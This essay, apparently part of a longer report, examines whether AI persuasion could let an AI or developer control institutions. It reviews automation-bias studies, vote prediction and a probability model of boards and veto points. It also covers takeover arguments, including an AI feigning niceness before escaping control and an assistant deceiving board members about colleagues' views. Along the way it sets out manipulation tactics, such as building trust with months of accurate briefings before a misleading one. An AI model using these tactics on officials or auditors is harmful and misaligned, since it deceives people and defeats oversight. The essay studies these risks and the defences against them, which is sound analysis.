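*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared the choices of serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with those of other people on several decision tasks. In one task, participants voted on whether to extend a small loan programme. Politicians were more inclined than citizens to continue it because of sunk costs, meaning money already spent that no decision can recover. Across the tasks, politicians were at least as prone to common errors as everyone else. A lobbyist could use the sunk-cost bias by reminding a planner how much the city has already spent on a road to a proposed development site.

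Other researchers disagree about how typical this result is. *In a League of Their Own* describes some studies that find politicians and citizens much alike, some that find mostly differences, and some that find both. Holding office does not reliably remove ordinary biases, but a persuader cannot assume that officials have the same biases as the public.

Judges have many of these biases too. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews experiments in which judges' estimates moved towards an arbitrary number, or judges reacted differently to the same facts when the wording changed. Judges also tend to use fewer considerations than they list. In one experiment on bail, a two-factor rule best described 75.5% of participants' decisions. American federal courts apply tests with up to thirteen factors in trademark disputes, but only two seem to affect the outcome, so a persuader who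 knew which two could ignore the rest.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Some read a sympathetic but legally irrelevant portrait of the defendant, and some read a lower court decision that departed from precedent. The portrait influenced the judges but not GPT-4o or a group of students. The result is fragile because only about eight judges read each of the four versions of the case, but it is still evidence that long experience does not make people immune to irrelevant appeals to sympathy.

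### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its quality justifies. It can occur without manipulation, as when a program misreads a scan by mistake and a doctor follows it. But someone who controlled the program could exploit the same habit by planting errors, as researchers did in several experiments. These experiments measure how often doctors accept bad recommendations, not whether an AI system could work out which falsehood would convince a particular doctor or persuade her after she objected.

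In 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in a trial called *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and all had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors' diagnostic scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so those who did may have lost more.

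Experienced specialists can make the same mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

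| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The design resembles the investment game in which Dezfouli's program returned money generously at first and then began keeping it. A persuader could likewise give the planner months of accurate briefings before a misleading one on an important decision.

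Explanations and sources may not solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a system that attaches medical sources to its answers. Forty-six doctors answered questions about skin diseases, saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could then revise their own answers.

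The system raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, because they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned only 23 right ones. But doctors were more likely to abandon a right answer for the system's wrong one when at least one of the sources seemed to support the system. They kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when none of the sources did.

The numbers are small, and the sources were not randomly assigned. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the sources. Still, the pattern suggests that a false claim about drainage would be more dangerous with a hydrologist's report attached, especially if the planner only skimmed it.

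Doctors also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must have left much of its help unused.

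*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, tested whether a chatbot's assessments appeared in doctors' notes. A program trained to identify which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help did barely better than chance, so the doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot wholesale. They may still have followed it in individual cases, and any influence it had where it agreed with them would not show in the notes.

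### Judges and risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. Most of these scores come from simple formulas, such as the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial of such a score, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who received the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their decisions were no more or less accurate about who would reoffend than those of judges without it.

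A 70% agreement rate can make the score look more influential than it is, because judges and the formula both use the defendant's record and would often agree anyway. If judges would have made the recommended decision 68% of the time without seeing the score, it raised agreement by only two percentage points.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges frequently override the scores and show no sign of over-relying on them. In Virginia, the scores' influence declined over time. Overriding the scores did not always improve decisions. In one study of 62 judges, those who beat the algorithm considered aggravating circumstances that it did not, while those who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which hardly predict misconduct.

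Judges' resistance to a score is weak evidence about how they would respond to a chatbot, which, unlike a score, can cite precedents and answer objections. The judges also saw scores from the same tool repeatedly and could learn its faults, whereas the doctors in most of these experiments had at most a few hours with theirs.

### Cadets, commanders and the Minab strike

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on over-reliance on AI in national security. It gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, and those who knew a little about it over-relied on it most.

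Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Each participant had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the participant could change their answer.

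In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences in skill and background. The two groups passed up correct advice about equally often, so a general reluctance to take advice does not explain the cadets' lower rates.

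Training is a plausible explanation, but this comparison can't prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also students, and no lives depended on their answers.

The adviser's description influenced the cadets more than the public. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Trusting a tested system more is sensible in general, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Someone who falsified a system's test record might therefore mislead officers more easily if they are careful enough to consider that record.

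Real targeting decisions involve more pressure. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, American commanders used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and identifying targets. Kahn and colleagues write that it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds, though many teams could work at once.

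One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the cause remains in dispute. Even if investigators confirm over-reliance, that would show that people deferred to a faulty recommendation, not that the software manipulated them.

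### Predicting votes and rulings

The published decisions of courts and parliaments are a good test of how predictable officials are. In 2017, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman used past data to predict US Supreme Court decisions from 1816 to 2015. Their model correctly predicted 71.9% of the justices' votes and 70.2% of the case outcomes. Over the most recent century of cases, it beat a simple rule based on the most common outcome by only about five percentage points.

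Knowing how colleagues vote helps more. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an earlier method that correctly predicted 83% of individual justices' votes from the other eight votes in the same case and the record of past cases, without using the case's subject matter. The method helps in understanding blocs on the court, but it requires the other eight votes, which a lobbyist trying to predict a justice's vote in advance would not have.

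In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent language models on 110 Supreme Court cases. A model first read a justice's earlier opinions and scored them on fourteen questions, such as whether the justice follows the text of a law or its purpose. It then used this profile, without the justice's name, to predict how the justice answered the main question in a new case. Each case appeared twice, once for the justice who wrote the Court's opinion and once for the justice who wrote the dissent. A model without a profile could not tell the two apart, so it was bound to average 50%.

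| | Author of the Court's opinion | Author of the dissent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a profile | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| With a profile | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |

The first row suggests that the models' answers mostly reflected memorized rulings by the Court. The profiles added information, and the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2% overall. But even with a profile, the models on average got dissenting justices' votes wrong more often than right. These past cases were also probably in the models' training data, so the figures do not show how well the models would predict new ones.

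In parliaments, knowing a member's party may be almost enough to predict their votes well. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had language models play 710 members and predict 27,770 votes from 2024. The models read speeches about each proposal with names and parties removed. The researchers scored them with weighted F1, which combines the share of predictions of each kind of vote that were correct with the share of actual votes of that kind that the model identified. The best model scored 0.793. Always predicting a vote in favour, which would have been right about 77% of the time, scored 0.666.

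Most of the improvement came from party membership. In tests with a smaller model, a member's name alone produced a score of 0.681. Adding the national party raised it to 0.722, and adding everything else, including age, gender and country, raised it only to 0.728. The best model almost never predicted abstentions, although politicians often abstain when their national party and European group disagree.

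Li and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate members of the US Congress and, according to Kreutner and colleagues, outperformed earlier methods. Party is an even stronger guide to votes in Congress. Members now side with their own party in roughly nine out of ten votes that divide the two parties, so a model can do only slightly better than assuming that everyone votes with their party.

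A forecast based on party is of limited use to persuaders, because they can't change a member's party before the vote. They need to know which members might break with their party and what would make them do so, but dissents and abstentions are among the votes the models predict worst.

A lobbyist who tested his speech on the simulated parliament might end up aiming it at the members least likely to listen. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches with versions that argued the opposite, simulated members of the far left and far right changed their votes much more than those in the centre. This is probably because the model's default political views were close to the centre, so it was less consistent when simulating views far from them.

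Models also have trouble working out the reasons behind unusual decisions. Lucau and Voicu asked six models to reconstruct the official justifications for 15 Romanian law proposals. The best three averaged above 4.6 out of 5 for similarity to the real justifications, as rated by another model. They did well on routine bills, such as those that put European directives into national law, but invented plausible reasons for politically unusual ones, where a persuader would most need to know the real reason.

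### What protects officials and what exposes them

Expertise seems to help people resist bad advice within their own field. The very experienced radiologists did better than their juniors, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses improved the work of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. Many officials, however, decide on matters outside their expertise. For example, a minister who trained as a lawyer may have to approve a vaccine contract or a reactor.

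People also defer more when advice is hard to check, according to the same review of medical education. Staff can help with this, as when the planner's engineers find an error in a drainage report that she would miss. But staff also decide what she reads, so a persuader may be able to influence her through them. Legislators depend on aides, party analysts and lobbyists to condense more material than they could read themselves. If a model invents reasons for an unusual bill and an aide repeats them in a summary, the summary could mislead legislators without anyone intending it. One study of bail found that judges relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation, so a persuader in such a court could influence the decision through the prosecutor, with little need to persuade the judge.

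Opposing advice is probably a stronger protection. Hackenburg and colleagues note that rival parties usually compete to influence consequential decisions, yet each participant in their experiments heard from only one side. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a simple kind of second opinion with 72 doctors. Half of the recommendations they saw from ChatGPT-5.1 contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on tests and a traffic light based on how three other models rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. A developer who controlled the planner's chatbot would also have to corrupt the other models or persuade her to ignore a red light.

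Accountability could make professionals either more or less likely to question software. A planner who expects a public inquiry if the site floods has more reason to check a claim than a volunteer with a pound at stake, but she might also follow the software because she could later blame it. None of these experiments put a professional's career at risk, so they cannot show which reaction is more common.

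Time pressure makes checking harder. The cadets had up to ten seconds to look at each aircraft. A planner may have months to assess an application, but an AI system that drafts the planner's briefings could still create urgency by raising a difficult question only the day before the deadline.

Public records give a persuader a better starting point with an official than with a stranger. He can learn from the planner's past decisions that she refuses any application without a noise survey. Personal information added little to a chatbot's persuasiveness in the experiments on the public, but that information didn't include years of reasoned decisions. Her colleagues and local journalists can read the same records, so if she suddenly approves a kind of application she has always refused, they can notice the change and ask her why.

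## From influencing individuals to controlling institutions

A lobbyist who gets the head of planning to approve a data centre has won one decision. To run her department through persuasion alone, he would have to keep winning, including on matters that nobody has raised yet, and win over everyone else whose consent the department needs. An AI system with the same aim would need six things:

1. Access to the people who decide.
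2. Repeated contact with them.
3. Effects that last until they act.
4. Agreement at every veto point, meaning every person or body whose consent the institution needs before it can act.
5. No rival persuader who can undo its work.
6. No detection, or none early enough to matter.

If each of the six conditions had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). But the conditions are not independent. A company whose software drafts the planner's briefings gets access, repeated contact and the chance to leave out the opposing case through a single contract, while a stranger who emails her gets none of these.

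### Access, time and opposition

Access is the condition that the Oxford researcher Felix Simon doubts most. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. The eight-week field experiment supports him, since the chatbot that Velez and colleagues built never raised its subject with 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade.

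Simon is writing about persuaders who have to reach the public, but an official's AI assistant already has her attention. If a city buys software that summarises planning applications, the planner reads its output every day as part of her job.

Persuasion fades over months, but if an assistant writes the briefing for the final meeting, the effect only has to last until the vote. Some decisions also stay in force after the decision-maker changes her mind. If the planner signs a ten-year contract with the assistant's supplier, the contract will still bind the city if she later regrets it.

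An official usually hears from rival persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a lobbying firm with the most capable AI could beat opponents who have a stronger case or more talented advocates. If both sides have equally good systems, their effects may partly cancel out, but the researchers' experiments could not measure how much, because each conversation had only one persuader.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company has to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. This conclusion applies best to a general chatbot, which has to bring up the topic it wants to influence while users are talking about something else. A planning assistant would not have to change the subject, since its users already talk to it about planning.

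### A model of votes and vetoes

Suppose the data centre needs a majority on a nine-member board, and each member independently has a 40% chance of supporting it. The chance of exactly k votes in favour is C(9, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of nine. This gives 16.7% for five votes, 7.4% for six, 2.1% for seven, 0.4% for eight and almost nothing for nine, so the chance of approval is about 27%.

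If a persuader raises every member's chance of voting yes from 40% to 50%, the board's chance of approving rises from 27% to 50%. The board's chance rises more than each member's because, in this case, a majority vote amplifies a change that affects everyone. A two-point increase per member, like the difference between the jobs letter and the drainage letter, raises the board's chance only to 31%.

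Suppose the city council and the water authority must also agree, and each has nine members. If each member has a 40% chance of voting yes, all three bodies approve about 2% of the time (0.27³). At 50%, they all approve 12.5% of the time. To get even odds, the persuader would have to raise the chance to about 63% for all 27 members.

These figures assume that members decide independently. If all 27 follow the same AI adviser, and it recommends the project 40% of the time, the three boards approve 40% of the time instead of 2%. No member is easier to persuade than before, but approval becomes more likely because they all vote the same way. Partial reliance also has a large effect. If the adviser's briefing determines every member's vote on 30% of proposals, and members decide independently on the rest, all three boards approve about 13% of proposals (0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.02). This is roughly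 what the persuader would have achieved by raising each member's chance of approving to 50%.

Boards that use different chatbots may still depend on the same source. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes how the Washington Post tested chatbots with questions about the American midterms. ChatGPT cited a website called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. One man controls the site, which he built with AI to influence such answers.

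A persuader can also link votes by changing what people expect of one another. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026), who writes for the research group Forethought, gives the example of persuading someone that all the other generals support a coup. The belief can become true, because each general who accepts it has a reason to join. An assistant could privately tell each board member that most colleagues favour the data centre, though members who discussed their views with one another would discover the deception.

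A dominant official has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Suppose four members of a nine-member board always vote with the chair, giving her side a majority. If her chance of supporting a proposal rises by ten points, so does its chance of passing. If all nine members instead voted independently, each with a 40% chance of support, the same increase for one member would raise the proposal's chance of passing by only 2.3 points. That member's vote would decide the outcome only when the other eight split four to four, which happens 23% of the time.

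| How members decide | One board approves | All three approve |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each 40% likely to support | 27% | 2% |
| Independently, each 50% likely to support | 50% | 12.5% |
| Four members of each board follow its chair, who is 40% likely to support | 40% | 6.4% |
| All 27 follow one adviser, which is 40% likely to support | 40% | 40% |

Repeated attempts also improve the developer's chances, by an amount that depends on the rules. If members decide independently and each has a 40% chance of approving, one board has about a 61% chance of approving at least once in three tries. If all three boards must approve in the same round, the chance of success within three rounds is only 6%. It rises to 22% if each approval stays valid while the developer tries the other boards again. These figures hold only if a board considers each new application afresh, and a board that has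 refused once may refuse again for the same reasons.

Winning one vote is far from controlling an institution. Someone with a 50% chance of winning each decision has about a 0.1% chance of winning ten in a row, and even with a 90% chance of winning each, the figure is only 35%. They can reduce the number of decisions they need to win by focusing on those that determine who decides later, such as who will succeed the planner or whether the software may approve small applications by itself.

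The 40% is invented, so the model shows how the conditions interact but doesn't estimate the likelihood of a real takeover. Members' votes in the model also start out independent, which is true of few real bodies. In the US Congress, members of the same party already vote together most of the time, which gives a persuader good reason to concentrate on party leaders.

### Where the main positions disagree

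Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known argument that persuasion could be a route to power. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8*, he lists social manipulation, along with hacking, strategy and making money, among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. The AI could use manipulation to escape human control, gain support and encourage the actions it wants. In one scenario, it improves itself, prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and then acts openly.

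Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together. An AI with a superpower in persuasion would have no effective rival by definition, so the scenario assumes this advantage instead of arguing for it. The experiments in which AI beat canvassers and debaters fall far short of testing for such an advantage, because they compared the AI with one person at a time, whereas an official also hears from colleagues, opponents and journalists.

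The summary also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He asks what would follow if a supercomputer were to people what an elephant is to a mouse. A commenter on the summary applies the objection to institutions, predicting that if a trading program came to dominate the stock market, people would shut down electronic trading and make buyers sign papers in person. Institutions can change their rules when they start losing, if they notice in time.

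Landgrebe and Smith reject an earlier step in the argument. As the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland reports in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, they see no reason to fear a robot revolt, because robots will never be superintelligent or have a will of their own. If they are right, no machine will ever try to win over the planner for its own purposes. But the six conditions do not include having a will. A developer can supply the goal, as operators did in the experiments where chatbots pushed a travel voucher on customers who needed a refund.

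Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may become very capable but deny that capability automatically brings power. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which they still call normal technologies. In their view, people decide how much access a system gets and can withdraw it. The charity experiment, in which Claude raised more than professional canvassers, weighs somewhat against their forecast about persuading people to act against their own interest, but people who give a few pence to Save the Children are hardly acting against their own interest.

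The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes no such firm position on what AI will be able to do. Its reasons for expecting smaller effects outside the laboratory mostly concern access and rivals, while Felix Simon's mostly concern access.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, draws a stronger conclusion from the lack of visible results. He argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency could use superhuman persuasion, it should be working somewhere by now, and he finds no evidence that it is. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, estimates that AI's broad persuasive ability, which includes building relationships and movements, is between that of a median person and a median professional. Linch adds that businesses which depend on persuasion have adopted language models no faster than other white-collar employers, while software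 companies have adopted them much faster. This suggests that the models are not yet as useful for selling as for coding.

Even so, Linch regards superhuman persuasion as key to many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. Linch uses "superhuman" to mean clearly better than the best human politicians and diplomats, but not able to hypnotise people. Linch and Tadepalli therefore disagree mainly about the future, and the absence of effects in 2026 is weak evidence about systems that do not exist yet.

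Much of the remaining disagreement comes from picturing different persuaders. Simon pictures a campaign that must win the attention of people who would rather do something else, while those who fear a takeover tend to picture a system that already works inside the institution. Even if the evidence that mass persuasion is difficult is sound, an official who consults the same assistant every morning could still be vulnerable to its influence.

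### Institutions that hand over decisions

An institution may also give an AI system power without being manipulated, because the system does good work. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies this way even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. Competition adds to the pressure to use AI, because an organisation that keeps slower human decision-makers falls behind one that does not.

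A planning department could hand its decisions to software in small steps. The software first summarises applications and then recommends decisions. When the planner has overruled it only four times in two years, the council lets it decide minor cases alone. Each step saves money and may well improve the decisions. By the end, the planner is too out of practice to recognise a bad recommendation, and the council no longer has the staff to do the work without the software.

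Landgrebe and Smith's arguments don't rule this out, because the software needs neither general intelligence nor a will. Scarce attention doesn't prevent it either, since the council asked for the advice. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about incentives, and how much it applies in practice depends on local conditions, such as whether the law requires a named person to sign each decision.

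The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* connects delegation with persuasion. It argues that trusting a persuasive AI will usually be in people's interest, so they are wrong to imagine it as a salesman. According to the post, what matters is whether they will notice when the AI's advice is off and care enough to investigate. The radiologists who accepted wrong ratings after a run of correct ones behaved much as the post predicts.

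Narayanan himself seems to expect considerable delegation. According to another forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he said in an interview that chief executives could, in the foreseeable future, leave most or all of the big decisions about running a company to AI. The post's author thinks this is hard to reconcile with calling the technology normal. Such delegation is consistent with the distinction between capability and power as long as executives can still take the decisions back, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they can.

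An AI system could also gain considerable influence over institutions through honest persuasion. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really benefits them and show them the evidence. It compares this to the work of a market maker, who earns a living as an intermediary between buyers and sellers who would otherwise have to find each other. An AI might offer the planner a flood barrier, the council new tax revenue and the water authority recycled cooling water, and so get past three veto points without making a misleading statement. The deal could still harm people who were left out of it, such as neighbours who will hear the cooling fans all night but do not sit on any of the boards.

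People can also use persuasive AI on other people, which doesn't require the AI to have aims of its own. David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, writes that politicians and campaign groups now use AI to write ballot initiatives, collect signatures for them and win votes. Where the law allows initiatives, a group can put a proposal to voters even if the legislature would have blocked it. The group avoids several veto points but then has to get the electorate's attention, which is also difficult.

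### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that when people's lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Supporters of this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, keeping a person at the wheel leads to more deaths. Amodei had also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI.

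Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that only some of them welcome it. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei had often spoken up for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

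Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Mills (2026) reports that he opposes handing over governance but thinks that giving AI more freedom in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases (*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). The Straits Times (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting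 humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*).

The two sets of remarks are compatible if governing is different from doing a task. The difference is clear when a machine designs a drug, but less clear in a planning department. Checking a flood calculation is a task, and deciding how much flood risk a neighbourhood should bear is governing, but recommending that an application be approved involves both. If the council adopts every recommendation unread, it has handed over some of its authority without voting to do so.

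All the companies involved sell competing products, so each had commercial reasons for its stance. Their actions may be better evidence than their statements. According to the Straits Times, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September. The company is therefore delegating tasks on a very large scale, but the figure doesn't show how much Claude influences the company's direction.

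### Rival advocates, audits, identity checks and divided powers

One remedy for AI persuasion is to give the people being persuaded an AI of their own. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check whether a politician's statement is supported by evidence and consistent with what the politician said before. AI could reduce the time and expertise these checks now require. Page argues for this idea but does not test it in an experiment. The nearest evidence is the trial in which ratings from three other models helped doctors resist ChatGPT's planted errors.

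A second system helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two advisers that both rely on the Ballot Brief would agree with each other, and both would mislead the board. Hackenburg and colleagues also worry that AI systems with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on their auditors. An inspector who compares the software's recommendations with what happened afterwards is in much less danger of this than one who relies on the software's own explanation of them.

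Outsiders can also audit what a chatbot says to everyone. The Washington Post did this in tests that uncovered an influence the chatbots' makers had apparently not intended. Such results go out of date quickly. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit organisations, but in the second round it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief. The tests counted citations, so they cannot show whether the site changed anyone's vote, and they would have missed any source that the chatbot used without citing it.

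Someone has to pay for these audits and act on the results. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research presented at a meeting of researchers and policy experts just before the midterms. The research found that election officials need more money and expertise to deal with AI, and better coordination with AI companies and civil society. A city planning department is unlikely to be better equipped.

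Identity checks address the separate problem of machines posing as people. They might have stopped the secret bots on Reddit, and they would make it harder for a developer to flood a public consultation with invented residents. The Bullshit Machines, a website about language models, points out that readers need some way to know that an author is real, but that authentication threatens the anonymity that political dissidents and persecuted minorities rely on. A city could reasonably check that people who comment on an application live nearby, but a national forum that required identity papers would silence some of the people it is most important to hear from. Neither check would affect the planner's assistant, because she already knows it is a machine.

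Divided powers are the oldest of these protections, and in the voting model they work better when each board has its own adviser. Three boards that follow the same adviser all approve a measure 40% of the time. If they follow separate advisers who judge independently, this falls to 6.4%, without any member becoming more critical. A city could therefore benefit a good deal if its council and its water authority bought their software from different suppliers and kept some staff who work without it. No experiment has tested this on real institutions, and independent advisers may be hard to find when a few companies supply most of the models.

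Such divisions also protect only as long as powerful people respect them, because a leader who can ignore the council does not need to persuade it. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon argues that persuasive AI matters far less than elected leaders who violate the rule of law and institutional checks and balances.

Another drawback of veto points is that they protect whatever is already in place. Suppose the city has adopted a shared adviser and now needs all three boards to agree to end the contract. If each member independently has a 40% chance of voting to end it, there is about a 2% chance that all three will agree. An institution that wants to be able to reverse its decisions would do better to let the adviser's contract expire every year unless all three boards vote to renew it.
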